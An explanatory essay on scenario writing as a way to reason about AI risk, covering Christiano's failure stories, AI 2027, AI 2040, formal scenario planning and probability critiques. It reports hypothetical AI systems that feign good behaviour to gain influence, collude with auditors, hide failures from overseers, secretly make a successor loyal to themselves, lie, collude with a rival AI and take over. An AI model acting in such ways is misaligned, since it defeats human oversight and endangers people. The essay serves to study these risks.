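# Story-Style Scenarios of AI Takeover and Transition as a Method of Reasoning about AI Risk

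## What these scenarios are, and how "What Failure Looks Like" works

A story-style AI scenario is a written account of how events could unfold as AI systems become far more capable than people. A takeover scenario ends with AI systems holding control that humans cannot win back. A transition scenario follows the world from today's AI to AI far beyond human ability, and may end well or badly. People who study AI risk have written such stories for years, mostly as blog posts, to persuade others and to work out their own views. One of the most discussed is *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who later led the language model alignment team at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, a research group, later published the much more detailed *AI 2027* (2025) and *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026).

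An AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Christiano gave this definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, and his more exact term for it is intent alignment. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at almost all relevant tasks, which is how *The Simple Case for AI Catastrophe in Four Steps* (2026) defines "superhuman". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Christiano's best guess in the interview was that it would take one to five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. Others expect takeoff to last weeks, and the length assumed affects which stories look plausible.

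Readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast, which is a claim that something will happen, with a stated or implied probability. A writer can consider a scenario the most likely single path to disaster and still think it improbable. A scenario also differs from an abstract argument, whose premises one can accept or reject without picturing a single event. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lays out the worry as numbered claims about the world by 2070, starting with the claim that it will become possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* has two premises: AI systems will improve until they are extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. The writer of a story has to decide what happens next and why nobody stops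 it, and often finds in doing so that a vague belief doesn't hold up. A plan is different again, because it sets out what somebody should do. AI 2040 comes close to being a plan, since it is a story of what its authors think should happen.

### Part I: getting what you measure

*What Failure Looks Like* tells a story in two parts, set in a world that already relies on AI for much of its work and has failed to solve intent alignment. Christiano rejects the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else, but concedes that a fast enough takeoff would look more like it, because AI would have less time to spread through the economy first.

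Part I depends on the idea that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning lets them search a vastly larger space of strategies for reaching those goals, but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure.

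A city that wants less crime, for example, can count only reported crime, so it might train its policing systems to reduce reports. At first this works, because better patrols prevent burglaries, which means fewer are reported. But reports also fall when victims find it harder to complain, and a system that searches widely enough will find that method too. Officials notice and improve the measure, perhaps by surveying residents about how safe they feel. This helps until the systems find ways to make people feel safe without making them safer. As policing grows more complicated, checking the measures becomes too hard for unaided humans, so the city automates the checking, but the automated checker also learns by trial and error from some easy measure. In Christiano's scenario, law enforcement ends up maintaining a false sense of security by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating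 citizens.

Much the same happens to corporate profits and legislation. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and a country that slows the process falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people can argue in good faith about whether the goals that AI systems pursue are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human reasoning has less and less effect on where society goes, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper."

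Christiano later filled in some of this in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In that story, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city so long as they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine. People respond sensibly, with more cameras, satellites and audits of the auditors, and the fixes hold for a long time. Eventually the systems for detecting trouble fail without any report showing it, and by then no human understands them well enough to notice.

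In the comments under Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann asked whether any of this is specific to AI, since human organisations also chase what is easy to measure. Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely refers to a few techniques of trying things and doing more of what works, and granted that advanced AI need not share this bias towards the measurable. Part I is therefore a prediction about AI built with those techniques. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, leaned towards thinking that people would solve Part I by default, since they could use AI to improve human reasoning too.

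### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part II of *What Failure Looks Like*, some systems have aims of their own, unlike the systems in Part I, which pursue the goals that training rewards. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, meaning ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. One of these policies might, by accident, aim at a world full of paperclips decades from now. If it understands its own situation well enough, it will score highly in training, because systems have to score highly to be deployed and trusted. A policy that simply aims to do the job also scores highly, so nobody can tell the two apart by their scores.

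Christiano is unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seeking could be common. But training modifies successful systems a little at a time, so developers might have a system that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thinks it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He considers it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even against a concerted effort to prevent it.

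An influence-seeking system would behave well for a long time, since being useful earns it more responsibility. Giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice a better strategy. There would be incidents, such as an automated company running off with the money. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a serious response. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. After that, an influence-seeking system has less to gain from behaving well. The collapse probably starts during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which pushes others into conditions unlike those they were trained on, and humans are left facing capable systems that they cannot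 get rid of. It could also happen without visible destruction, for example if military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

The weakest part of this scenario is the claim that the AI systems would fail together. In the comment thread, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police one another. He offered the comparison that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup tomorrow, but that hardly makes it likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away at once without strong coordination. Ngo thought coordination looked difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) later limited the claim to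 a class of AI systems that developers produce in a certain way. This makes the claim somewhat more plausible, since systems with a common origin could share a flaw, but the flaw would not necessarily appear in all of them at the same time.

### Why the story has so few details

*What Failure Looks Like* gives no dates and names no company or country. The only people it names are Alice and Bob. Christiano writes that the concern about influence-seeking "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training" and would apply whether the dangerous reasoning happens inside one computer or across a whole economy of interacting systems. Near the end, he admits, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

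A fully specified path has a small chance of coming true, because each detail a writer adds may not happen. That does not weaken Christiano's worry, which is about what many paths share, namely training that routinely produces influence-seekers and people who cannot select against them. A fire inspector can be confident that a building with bad wiring and blocked exits is dangerous without knowing which socket will start the fire. Christiano made the same point in the 2023 talk, telling the audience that one could cut almost any single step and some risk would remain.

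Some details matter more than others, though. At the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano goes through ways to vary the plot. How much the AI systems rely on planning or deduction makes little difference. But the story becomes much scarier with a faster takeoff, and significantly less scary with a slower one, because people would have time to solve the problems as they arose. Christiano also describes the method fairly, at its best, when he calls the story one entry in a long series of gradually improving ones and says he expects that thinking concretely about stories may change his views on alignment.

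About a year after the post appeared, Ngo went back to it for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell what the failing systems were doing, or whether they needed control of armies or of basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent. He lowered his credence in the scenario as a result. Shah agreed that the post was light on concrete details but still found its abstract stories more compelling than the usual ones, in which people ignore the danger. Ngo's complaint seems more serious. A story that fits almost any course of events is hard to refute, so watching events unfold teaches us little about whether it is right. AI 2027 gives dates and a cast of actors, so it fits fewer possible futures but is easier to check against events.

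### Two objections, and "business as usual"

In the comments, Wei Dai objected mainly that AI could go wrong in too many separate ways for one story, even one this broad, to cover most of the probability. Dai listed five other ways. AI-powered persuasion could leave all humans effectively insane. Groups of people could settle the universe and build supposed utopias that are in fact terrible. A country could let its whole economy merge under one AI, which then turns on humanity. AI systems could lock in a mistaken version of human values. The stereotype that Christiano had rejected could also come true.

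Christiano replied that the merging economy and the stereotype were risk factors, which would make the dangers in the post worse without changing their basic form, and that the other three were different problems from intent alignment. He also said he told a "business as usual" story because a sceptic can reject the whole risk by rejecting any one part of a scenario, such as a war, a sudden takeoff or negligent officials. Without those parts, the sceptic has to say whether the basic danger exists. This is a good reason, and it explains much of the post's flatness. Dai was not satisfied with the classification, and thought that mass manipulation looked like an extreme case of Part I. Dai also worried that readers would remember the risk in a vivid story as the main or only one.

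Carl Shulman thought the wording had already misled people, because "influence" sounds like persuasion. Dylan Matthews had read it that way in a Vox article, describing a future in which humans become irrelevant or take bad advice from machines. On Shulman's reading, the story ends with AI systems in control of military force that humanity cannot overcome, and he thought readers should understand that. Christiano largely agreed. He accepted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He also called Part I misleading in one respect, because the slow loss of control it describes might last only a year or so before something much worse. He had focused on that period because it held the last chances to change course, and it would be far too late to do so once robot armies were killing people.

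The exchange also clarified that Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story describes the kind of failure he thought most likely if people did fail, so it leans towards near misses, in which people solve a good part of the problem and still lose. Someone who expects things to go badly by default would write a cruder story.

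### Whether researchers agreed on a story

By 2020 several rival stories were in circulation, and the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked researchers which of them they believed. In August 2020 it went to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The five were a single hostile AI that quickly takes over (labelled "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book), the two parts of Christiano's post, counted separately, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

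The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got 20%, although most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians don't reflect agreement that the scenarios are about equally likely. For every scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents put at least three of the options at 10% or below. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field.

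These figures are more than six years old, and the survey's organisers acknowledged that it had flaws. The scenarios overlapped, and some respondents could not tell whether to count a catastrophe that well-aligned AI would have prevented. Still, the survey is decent evidence that people who had thought hard about the question and read the same few posts still disagreed.

Writers have not obviously converged on one story since. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes moving from a version of Christiano's story to a different default picture of how AI goes wrong. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) builds on an idea that its author finds only partly developed in Christiano's post. It objects that most well-known stories, including AI 2027, pit a brilliant AI against reasonably competent humans, when a moderately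 superhuman AI might be enough if people ignore the warnings or volunteer to help it.

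## How AI 2027 and AI 2040 were built, and how formal scenario planning differs

*AI 2027* supplies most of the detail that Christiano left out. It dates every chapter and estimates the computing power and research speed of two fictional companies racing each other, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and had written a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked out the content with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They published it in April 2025 and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

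### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain in *AI 2027* (2025) that they began at the present day and kept asking what would happen next. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the following one, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times, without aiming for any particular ending. Starting over is tedious, but writing a later chapter often reveals that an earlier one can't be right, for example because a government would have reacted sooner.

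Kokotajlo and colleagues first finished the "race" ending of AI 2027, in which humanity dies. They wrote what seemed most plausible to them. They added the "slowdown" ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For that ending, they asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Because they chose this outcome in advance, it would be a mistake to read the two endings as equally likely forecasts.

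For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is measured with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026. The multiplier is about 4 once AI outperforms the best human programmers and 25 once it outperforms the best human AI researchers, and it keeps rising. This feedback is why so much happens in 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so that year's events could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Separate research supplements cover computing power, timelines,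 takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might develop.

The story also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments, companies and AIs as events unfold. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts at the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose that moment because it is the last one that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

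A game like this helps reveal reactions that a lone writer would miss, because a player is trying to win on China's behalf. But every game starts from the authors' own version of April 2027, so running more games can't show whether the world will reach that situation.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of AI governance and technical experts. Those who agreed to be named include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about fast AI progress, so being listed does not imply endorsement. Alexander then volunteered to rewrite the text, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

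### The plot

In 2026 OpenBrain starts using AI to speed up its own research, while China, short of chips, begins to merge its AI companies' efforts. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and China steals one of its models. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself instead of the company. Researchers find circumstantial evidence of this. A whistleblower leaks their memo, the public is furious, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story splits in October 2027, when the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China's DeepCent only two months behind. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials and the military and later uses a peace deal to hide a secret agreement with China's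 AI. A joint successor replaces both AIs, fills the world with robot factories, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Outside experts catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, and OpenBrain rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, which uses its power mostly well, gives China's misaligned AI resources in space in exchange for its cooperation, and oversees a boom.

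If two people changed their votes, one ending would turn into the other. But the slowdown ending also requires researchers to find, by January 2028, a training method that works. That is about three months after the vote, and they happen to find one. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap. They endorse the choice to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the choices that follow it.

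### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns the group's scenario-writing method into a test for policies. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and looks for the places where the story stops being plausible.

One of the two questions a scenario writer keeps asking is "what happens next?", which helps show what a slogan leaves out. Many people want the US to beat China to human-level AI. The group borrows a reply from the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. "Win the race" doesn't specify whether the US would sabotage Chinese computers, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the growth until China caught up.

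The other question is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a story works only because somebody overlooks an obvious advantage, the writer has made an optimistic assumption without noticing. The same question applies to the AIs. In many older takeover stories the AI escapes from its data centre, but AI 2027 keeps Agent-4 inside, on the view that people would eventually notice an escape and that Agent-4 would gain too little from it to justify the risk.

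The group's best example comes from drafting its next scenario, in which it wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways to cheat, so a robust agreement needs a way to verify that the other side has stopped. Much of the technology for this did not exist, so the group went back and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The change also altered the group's real policy priorities, since a government that wants the option of a pause in a few years has to start funding the tools now.

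AI 2027 had already depicted a failure similar to the one this programme addresses. In its slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats hold talks in December 2027 about a pause but reach no agreement, partly because neither government believes the available mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty. AI 2027 attributes the failure more to politics than to engineering, though, so better tools might not have been enough.

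Scrutiny can also show that a policy is irrelevant. Suppose that in 2026 Congress makes AI companies strictly liable for harm, and a year later OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent. It is hard to write the next scene so that the liability law determines OpenBrain's choice. The group concedes that a defender of the law could reply that it addresses other dangers, or part of this one. It then asks how far the writer has to depart from the expected story before the policy makes a difference.

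Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which isn't sufficient reason to award the contract. Failing seems more informative, although a writer may also fail for lack of imagination. A commenter on the post raised the more serious problem that leaders often act from ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The group allows for irrational actors as long as the writer makes the reasons explicit. This rule is fair, but it weakens the test because a writer can then explain away almost any convenient mistake.

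### AI 2040: a story about what should happen

The next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. When they launched it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues called it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies have to make all their AI research public so that governments can see what they are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together.

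In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A but doesn't expect them to. The effects that follow adoption are predictions, so most of the story is a conditional forecast of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternative branches, labelled B, C, D and S, which cover the other main ways the US could respond or fail to respond. Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier AI progress.

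*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Plan A as a wish list. In the story, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and only just in time. Assuming that they carry it out is a sensible way to find out whether the plan would work, but it can't show whether anyone would adopt it. One reader, Tóth Csaba, raised the question of adoption in the comments under the launch post, asking why the US government doesn't simply take over the AI companies if voters dislike them and officials believe that superintelligence is coming. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the President does something close to that, using the Defense Production Act to merge OpenBrain's American rivals into OpenBrain.

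### Formal scenario planning

The older tradition of scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. He wanted officials to consider possibilities they preferred not to think about. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adapted the practice for business. Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain, and gave managers several contrasting futures against which to test their decisions. The aim was to find decisions that would work in more than one future, so managers did not have to predict which one would happen. One of the futures included a sharp rise in the price of oil. When the price jumped in late 1973, Shell's managers had, by Wack's account, already thought through such a world.

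The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), applies this approach to AI. The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly and whose outcome is unknown, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. That makes 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 update it separated the loss of jobs from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties:

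- how capable AI becomes
- how widely access to it spreads
- how secure and controllable it is
- how much people use it
- how many workers it displaces
- how far countries cooperate

The office then rewrote all the stories. AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios and continues in two more. In Slow Burn, one of the two where progress slows, AI causes less disruption than expected. In the other, Open Frontier, freely available models help criminals and hostile states do serious damage. The fifth scenario, Take-Off, resembles AI 2027. The US and China are in an arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals have gained significant control over critical systems.

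None of the five scenarios includes a response from the UK government. This is deliberate, though it looks strange when large numbers of British office workers lose their jobs and the government does nothing. A department can add its own policy to each scenario and ask how that policy would fare, which would be harder if the scenarios already included a British response. The office also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

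In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios called the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Advanced AI*). It used morphological analysis, which means listing the factors that matter and the values each could take, then going through the combinations. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. This gave 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised them with the help of 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. It considered assigning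 likelihoods but decided against it.

This procedure relies on much of the same judgement as asking what happens next, though it looks more objective. The team threw out every combination in which the US and China are in an all-out AI race before AI can greatly speed up AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't yet care enough. AI 2027 comes close to that combination, with China starting to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, when AI has made OpenBrain's progress on algorithms only 50% faster. The team also left out worlds where powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought them less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. Counting the scenarios is therefore a misleading way to judge how likely misuse is.

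| | AI 2027 | AI 2040 | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | One path with two endings | One main path, compared with four other plans | Five | Five, with alternative endings |
| How the authors choose them | By asking what would happen next | By starting from the policy they favour | By combining critical uncertainties, with an expert vote in the original set | By combining nine yes-or-no factors and grouping the results |
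| Probabilities | The main path is a best guess, with forecasts in supplements | Adoption is not a forecast, but its effects are | None | None |
| Policy | Part of what the authors predict | The thing they are testing | No UK response | Varies between futures |
| Purpose | Accurate prediction and public debate | Recommending and testing a plan | Letting departments test their own policies | Finding policies that work in many futures |

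### What AI 2027 borrows and what it drops

AI 2027 takes its games from the military side of the tradition. It compares its approach to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. RAND, where Kahn worked, now runs games about advanced AI, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number in the hundreds. Like many planning exercises, AI 2027 has a branch, but it lacks the range of contrasting futures at the core of Wack's method. Its two endings share everything up to October 2027, including very fast progress, a close Chinese rival and an AI that has turned against its makers. A policy could do well in both endings and still waste money if AI progress stalls.

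In the Plateau scenario, a company called FrontierAI bets on a final, enormous training run, and the story splits on whether the run pays off, which nobody in the story can choose. AI 2027 instead splits on a decision. That suits authors who want to show decision-makers what depends on them, but it leaves the technical assumptions the same in both branches.

In return, AI 2027 offers a sequence of events. The British scenarios mostly describe 2030 factor by factor and say less about who did what to bring it about, so readers have few chances to object that some actor would never have done that. The Centre for Future Generations, which names *What 2026 Looks Like* as one of its models, used both approaches. It chose its futures by combining factors, then wrote each one up year by year.

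The AI Futures Project distinguishes the two methods by purpose. Scenario planning explores the range of possibilities and prepares for different contingencies, while scenario scrutiny tests and strengthens a single plan. This distinction suggests using the two together, since a plan can survive scrutiny in the world its author expects but fail in a different one. The group acknowledges this, warning that even a best guess may not be very likely, and wants many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

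The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative to AI 2027, and its blog later carried *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. The day after AI 2040 appeared, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. He would like to see scenarios about an indefinite halt, the US regulating at home before seeking a treaty, international limits on AI chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI. He also wants variations on Plan A that answer its critics. For instance, Tom Davidson objects that the plan allows a buildup of huge amounts of computing power that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed, and Larsen suggests a version that limits the hardware instead.

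A collection like that would restore some of the variety lost in AI 2027, though probably not all of it. The people most willing to spend months writing such a story tend to expect AI to change everything soon. Every item on Larsen's list is a way of managing very powerful AI, and none covers a world where progress slows by itself, as it does in two of the five British scenarios.

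## What detail does to probability, and how the predictions have fared

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. If there is a 40% chance that China steals a leading American AI model, the chance that it does so in early 2027 is at most 40%, and probably much lower. By the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. Christiano acknowledged this when he called any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely.

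Adding detail to a scenario often makes it seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, even though it can't come true unless the shorter one does. The invasion gives relations a reason to break down, which makes the whole story easier to believe.

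Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply this to the AI scenarios that security planners commission, and warn that the more events a scenario contains, the more likely it will seem. They also suggest that a scenario should rewrite the future as little as possible, and give an imminent "singularity" as an example of what to leave out. A planner who followed this advice in 2025 would have rejected AI 2027 without looking at the evidence for it. It seems better to keep the vivid story and lower one's estimate of its probability.

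Writers also overestimate how likely their own scenarios are. People rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and someone who has spent months on a scenario can imagine it easily. Writing several scenarios doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of countries they studied. They raised their estimates for so many of the possibilities that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was larger among flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, apparently because they could see how almost anything might happen. The large collection of competing scenarios that Larsen wants would need someone to keep their combined probability from exceeding 100%.

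The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. Writing a concrete scenario may make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts the story skips, and they may then anchor on the one future they wrote down. Readers also can't tell which parts the writers are sure of, since it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". They also can't tell which details the conclusion depends on, so debates get stuck on minor ones. The group added footnotes and expandable boxes to AI 2027 to deal with this, and they help the readers who open them.

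### Marcus's multiplication

Gary Marcus took the conjunction rule much further in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where he calls the story "a house of improbable longshots." He supposes that it needs eight of them, such as reliable AI agents, new ways for models to reason, and particular political choices. He gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The probability of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he concludes is far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

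Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is correct, but the result depends on the probabilities used. Later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so each step needs its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. It may be unlikely that a company will have an AI that outperforms every human researcher in 2027, but if it does, it is quite likely to use that AI to build the next one. Eight steps at 80% each give 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while eight steps at 50% each give about 0.4%.

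This shows that Marcus's number doesn't follow from the story having many steps, but it doesn't establish 17% either, because nobody has shown that each step of AI 2027 deserves 80%. AI 2027 doesn't give a probability for each step, and Marcus reasonably complains about this. Even at 17%, the story is about five times as likely to fail somewhere as to come true.

A story can also be much less probable than its ending, because the ending's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths that lead to it. If there were 500 mutually exclusive ways for humans to lose control of AI, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, every story would look negligible, but the total probability would be 10%. Marcus's figure is for a very particular event, in which bioengineered pets replace humanity within a decade. A tiny number may well be right for that event, but we can infer little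 from it about loss of control in general.

But this reply requires someone to show that the other paths exist. The 500 might all depend on AI speeding up AI research enormously, and if it didn't, none of them would happen. One could also add up the many paths on which things go fine. So counting paths can't settle the question without an argument about what most of them have in common, which is the kind of argument Christiano was making.

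Marcus also points out that if AI agents are late, everything after them "gets moved back". That is true, but a delay makes the story's dates less likely, and when he multiplies the probabilities he treats the delay as if it had removed the danger.

### Why the title says 2027

The modal year for an event is the single most likely one, and the median year is the first by which the event is at least 50% likely to have happened. The two can be years apart. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the remaining 46% spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is 2027, but the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 is only 23%. The running total passes 50% in 2030, so 2030 is the median year.

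Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and partly because changing the story would have been a nuisance. Some of his co-authors had later medians, ranging into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five futures would be slower.

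The method of writing also tends to shorten the timeline. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, notes that the scenario was written step by step, with the most plausible next step chosen each time. Each stage of a plan can run a little early or very late, so a schedule that gives every stage its most likely duration will usually be too short.

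The authors disclosed all this, but the difference between Kokotajlo's mode and median was in a footnote and the year was in the title, so many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors expected superintelligence. When the authors later gave longer timelines, they seemed to be retreating from a prediction that most of them had never made. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct the misunderstanding.

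### The timeline model and its critics

AI 2027 came with a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed the code and concluded that the model was pretty bad. One of the model's two methods started from the "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. The model gave a large share of its weight to a version in which they grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

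If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Another critic replaced the starting value of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026. This suggests that the forecast depends little on data about what AI can do today. titotal also objected that the 10% was close to arbitrary and that the original model included no uncertainty about it.

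Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, corrected several mistakes and dropped one argument that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, if it supported either. They didn't accept that the core conclusion had been refuted. Lifland found some acceleration plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. A revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to build a better one.

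The challenge is fair, but the least bad model may still be uninformative. The team has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. It added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

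The team had also publicised a graph with the wrong curve, which didn't closely match the model's typical path to superhuman coders in 2027. The error changes the verdict on the forecast. By early 2026, real time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model, which would put the prediction on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, which would put it well behind.

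Some defenders thought all this missed the point because the story had never depended on the model. One described the model as a quick sanity check on beliefs the authors held for other reasons. Kokotajlo thought this understated its role. He said the team wrote the story and the research supplements in parallel for months. The computing forecasts were used directly in the plot, while the timeline model served mostly as a check, and the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The team estimated that the timeline model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

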